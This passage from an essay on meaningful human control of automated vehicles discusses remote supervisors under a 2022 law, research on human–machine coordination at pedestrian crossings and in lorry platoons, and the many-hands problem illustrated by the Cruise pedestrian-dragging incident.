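2. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre or doesn't.
3. The vehicle checks an instruction from the supervisor and refuses it if it would endanger anyone.

The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that it is necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped because of a problem. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have technical qualifications and training. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone does the job and insure that person against liability.

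This is a fairly direct legal version of tracing, since it puts a trained person with known duties in the chain. It also follows the rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability, because the supervisor doesn't have to watch the road continuously. But supervisors depend on information from the vehicle, and a car that mistook a woman underneath it for a side impact might not have requested approval before pulling over. The law also can't prevent the kind of mistake the agent made in Michigan, and it sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. An engineer supporting too many vehicles could easily become a moral crumple zone.

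### Coordination as a problem of control

Remote staff deal with one car at a time, but on a city street many people have to predict what the cars will do. A pedestrian who crosses away from a zebra crossing relies on small cues that a car is slowing down, and an automated car may not give the usual ones. Other pedestrians may learn that automated cars always stop, and deliberately step out in front of them. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) compare three ways of dealing with these problems, which they take from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids.

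| Strategy | Example | Values it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Make automated cars drive like people | Speeding where most drivers speed | Safety, democracy, accountability |
| Make people adapt to automated cars | Speed limiters, or wearable devices that buzz pedestrians | Autonomy, dignity, freedom, justice, privacy |
| Keep a driver for difficult situations | Manual driving in busy streets | Innovation, safety, productive or free time |

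The first strategy harms democracy because designers would in effect repeal traffic laws that elected bodies approved. A judge can ask a human driver to justify breaking a rule in an emergency, but a car that copies common habits breaks the rule without a justification. The second strategy is particularly unfair to pedestrians, who never chose to have automated cars on their streets. The third brings back all the problems of handovers and isn't available in a robotaxi that has no driver.

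Mecacci and colleagues argue that these harms all arise because each strategy takes control away from somebody or gives it to the wrong person. Designers gain power that belongs to lawmakers, pedestrians lose power over their own movements, and drivers get a kind of control they can't exercise well. Asking who should control which part of the system, and when, might therefore reduce the harms without giving up automation.

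Their example is a zebra crossing. They put the people involved on four levels:

1. pedestrians and other vulnerable road users;
2. drivers and passengers;
3. vehicle designers;
4. the road authority.

The system should follow the reasons of the lowest level that is compatible with all the levels above it. A pedestrian who crosses lawfully comes first, so the cars stop. If a driver refuses to stop, the car overrides them. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, that wish conflicts with the higher levels, and the people in the car may decide what to do, such as honking or steering carefully around. The car still mustn't hurt the pedestrian, because the road authority's concern for safety still applies. To protect pedestrians, the researchers ranked them below drivers, which gives them priority. The proximity scale itself doesn't determine this order.

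The example does not cover an empty car, because nobody is on the second level to decide. Remote staff could decide instead, though the pedestrian could then delay a staff member as well as the car.

Tracing raises a more serious difficulty. Mecacci and colleagues write that the system should never respond to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness that tracing requires, and they suggest educating pedestrians. Taken literally, this would mean ignoring a five-year-old on the crossing. They can't intend this, and the theory allows a better answer, because the people whose reasons a car tracks needn't be the people who satisfy tracing. The car should stop for the child, and an adult who designed or approved the car should answer for it if it doesn't.

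The argument is also too broad to rest on the example of a single crossing. The three strategies plausibly redistribute control, but conflicts between people remain even if every harm is called a loss of control. Mecacci and colleagues admit that some compromise remains. For instance, they suggest that cars might be allowed some speeding where safety is less at risk, if the road authority agreed.

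### Several drivers in one platoon

In a platoon of lorries, several people may have reasons for what one lorry does. The lorries behind copy the first one's movements with a gap of perhaps 0.3 seconds, or about seven metres at 80 km/h. Their drivers can see little except the lorry in front. In *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018) use a fictional case to ask who controls such a lorry.

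John leads a platoon from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. He dislikes the signposted exit and decides to take the next one without telling anybody. Some of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others follow John and get stuck in a provincial town. Their boss, Mr Bos, fires everyone who arrives late, because each of them had a steering wheel and could have used it.

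The researchers disagree with Mr Bos. John was in meaningful control, since the platoon followed his plan and he knew he would be responsible for it. The drivers who followed him were not in meaningful control, because their lorries responded to steering but not to their plan to reach Rotterdam. The researchers say the same of the drivers who got out in time. They were lucky, because if they had reacted a little later, their lorries wouldn't have followed their plan either.

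The researchers recommend that a lorry follow the leader only while the leader's plan is compatible with its own driver's plan. In the story, each lorry would then have left at the correct exit by itself, so more automation would have given the drivers more control. The researchers also want the leader to receive information about the other drivers and their lorries, and argue that a following driver shouldn't be responsible for the lorry's physical movements while it is in the platoon.

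This works well for a missed exit, which somebody can foresee. Their more general advice, that each part of the system should respond to as many relevant reasons as possible, is less helpful when the reasons conflict. If the leader sees an accident on the slip road, a lorry due to exit there has a reason to leave the motorway and a reason to stay on it, and it can't do both. If the following lorries had no drivers, the plan to reach Rotterdam would belong to the company, and Mr Bos, who presumably chose the system, would have no driver to fire for missing the exit.

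### The objection from many hands

Mecacci and colleagues accept that an engineer or policymaker can be in control of a car without doing anything at that moment and without a clear, direct causal connection to what the car does. Critics can object that this stretches the word "control" too far. Someone who likes the way a robotaxi drives doesn't control it, even though it is behaving as their reasons require.

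Tracking can answer this objection, because it concerns what would happen if the reasons were different. If I changed my mind about how robotaxis should drive, nothing would happen, but if a council lowered the speed limit, they would slow down. By the same test, an engineer who left the company two years ago no longer controls the cars, because she can't change the rule she wrote, though she may still be responsible for it. For control to continue, the company has to give the rule to someone who understands it and can change it.

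The objection from many hands is harder to answer. The objection is that although all these people have some control, responsibility spread over so many of them rests with none. One reply is that sharing an action doesn't reduce each person's responsibility. If two people push a stranger's car into a river, each is fully to blame.

Both of those people know what they are doing, but in a large company the knowledge is divided as well as the work. An engineer who improves collision detection may not know that the car pulls over after a side impact, while the engineer who wrote the pullover response may assume that the detection is reliable. Each did a reasonable job, but neither understood that the combination could drag a person along a street. If nobody else understood it either, the objection succeeds, because nobody satisfied the tracing condition, however many people influenced the design.

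Even when many people know about a problem, they may not disclose it, because it is easy to stay silent when others could speak. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials the next day, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Cruise pedestrian dragging video driverless report*, an unofficial copy of a news article. Nobody in those meetings pointed it out.

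Control through design and institutions can therefore be real control, but a company can't secure it just by having many competent people. For each decision that could seriously hurt someone, such as what a car does after a collision, one person should be required to understand how the parts work together and have the power to keep the cars off the road. That person would also need enough time and independence to use this power, or they would take the blame without having real control. Others would still share the responsibility.

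The California regulator showed how strong institutional control can be when it took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads without changing their software. But it did so three weeks after the crash, and it first had to find out what the car had done. Regulators also lack information they need to judge whether 70 people are enough for 3,000 cars, because the companies haven't published how often the cars signal for help.
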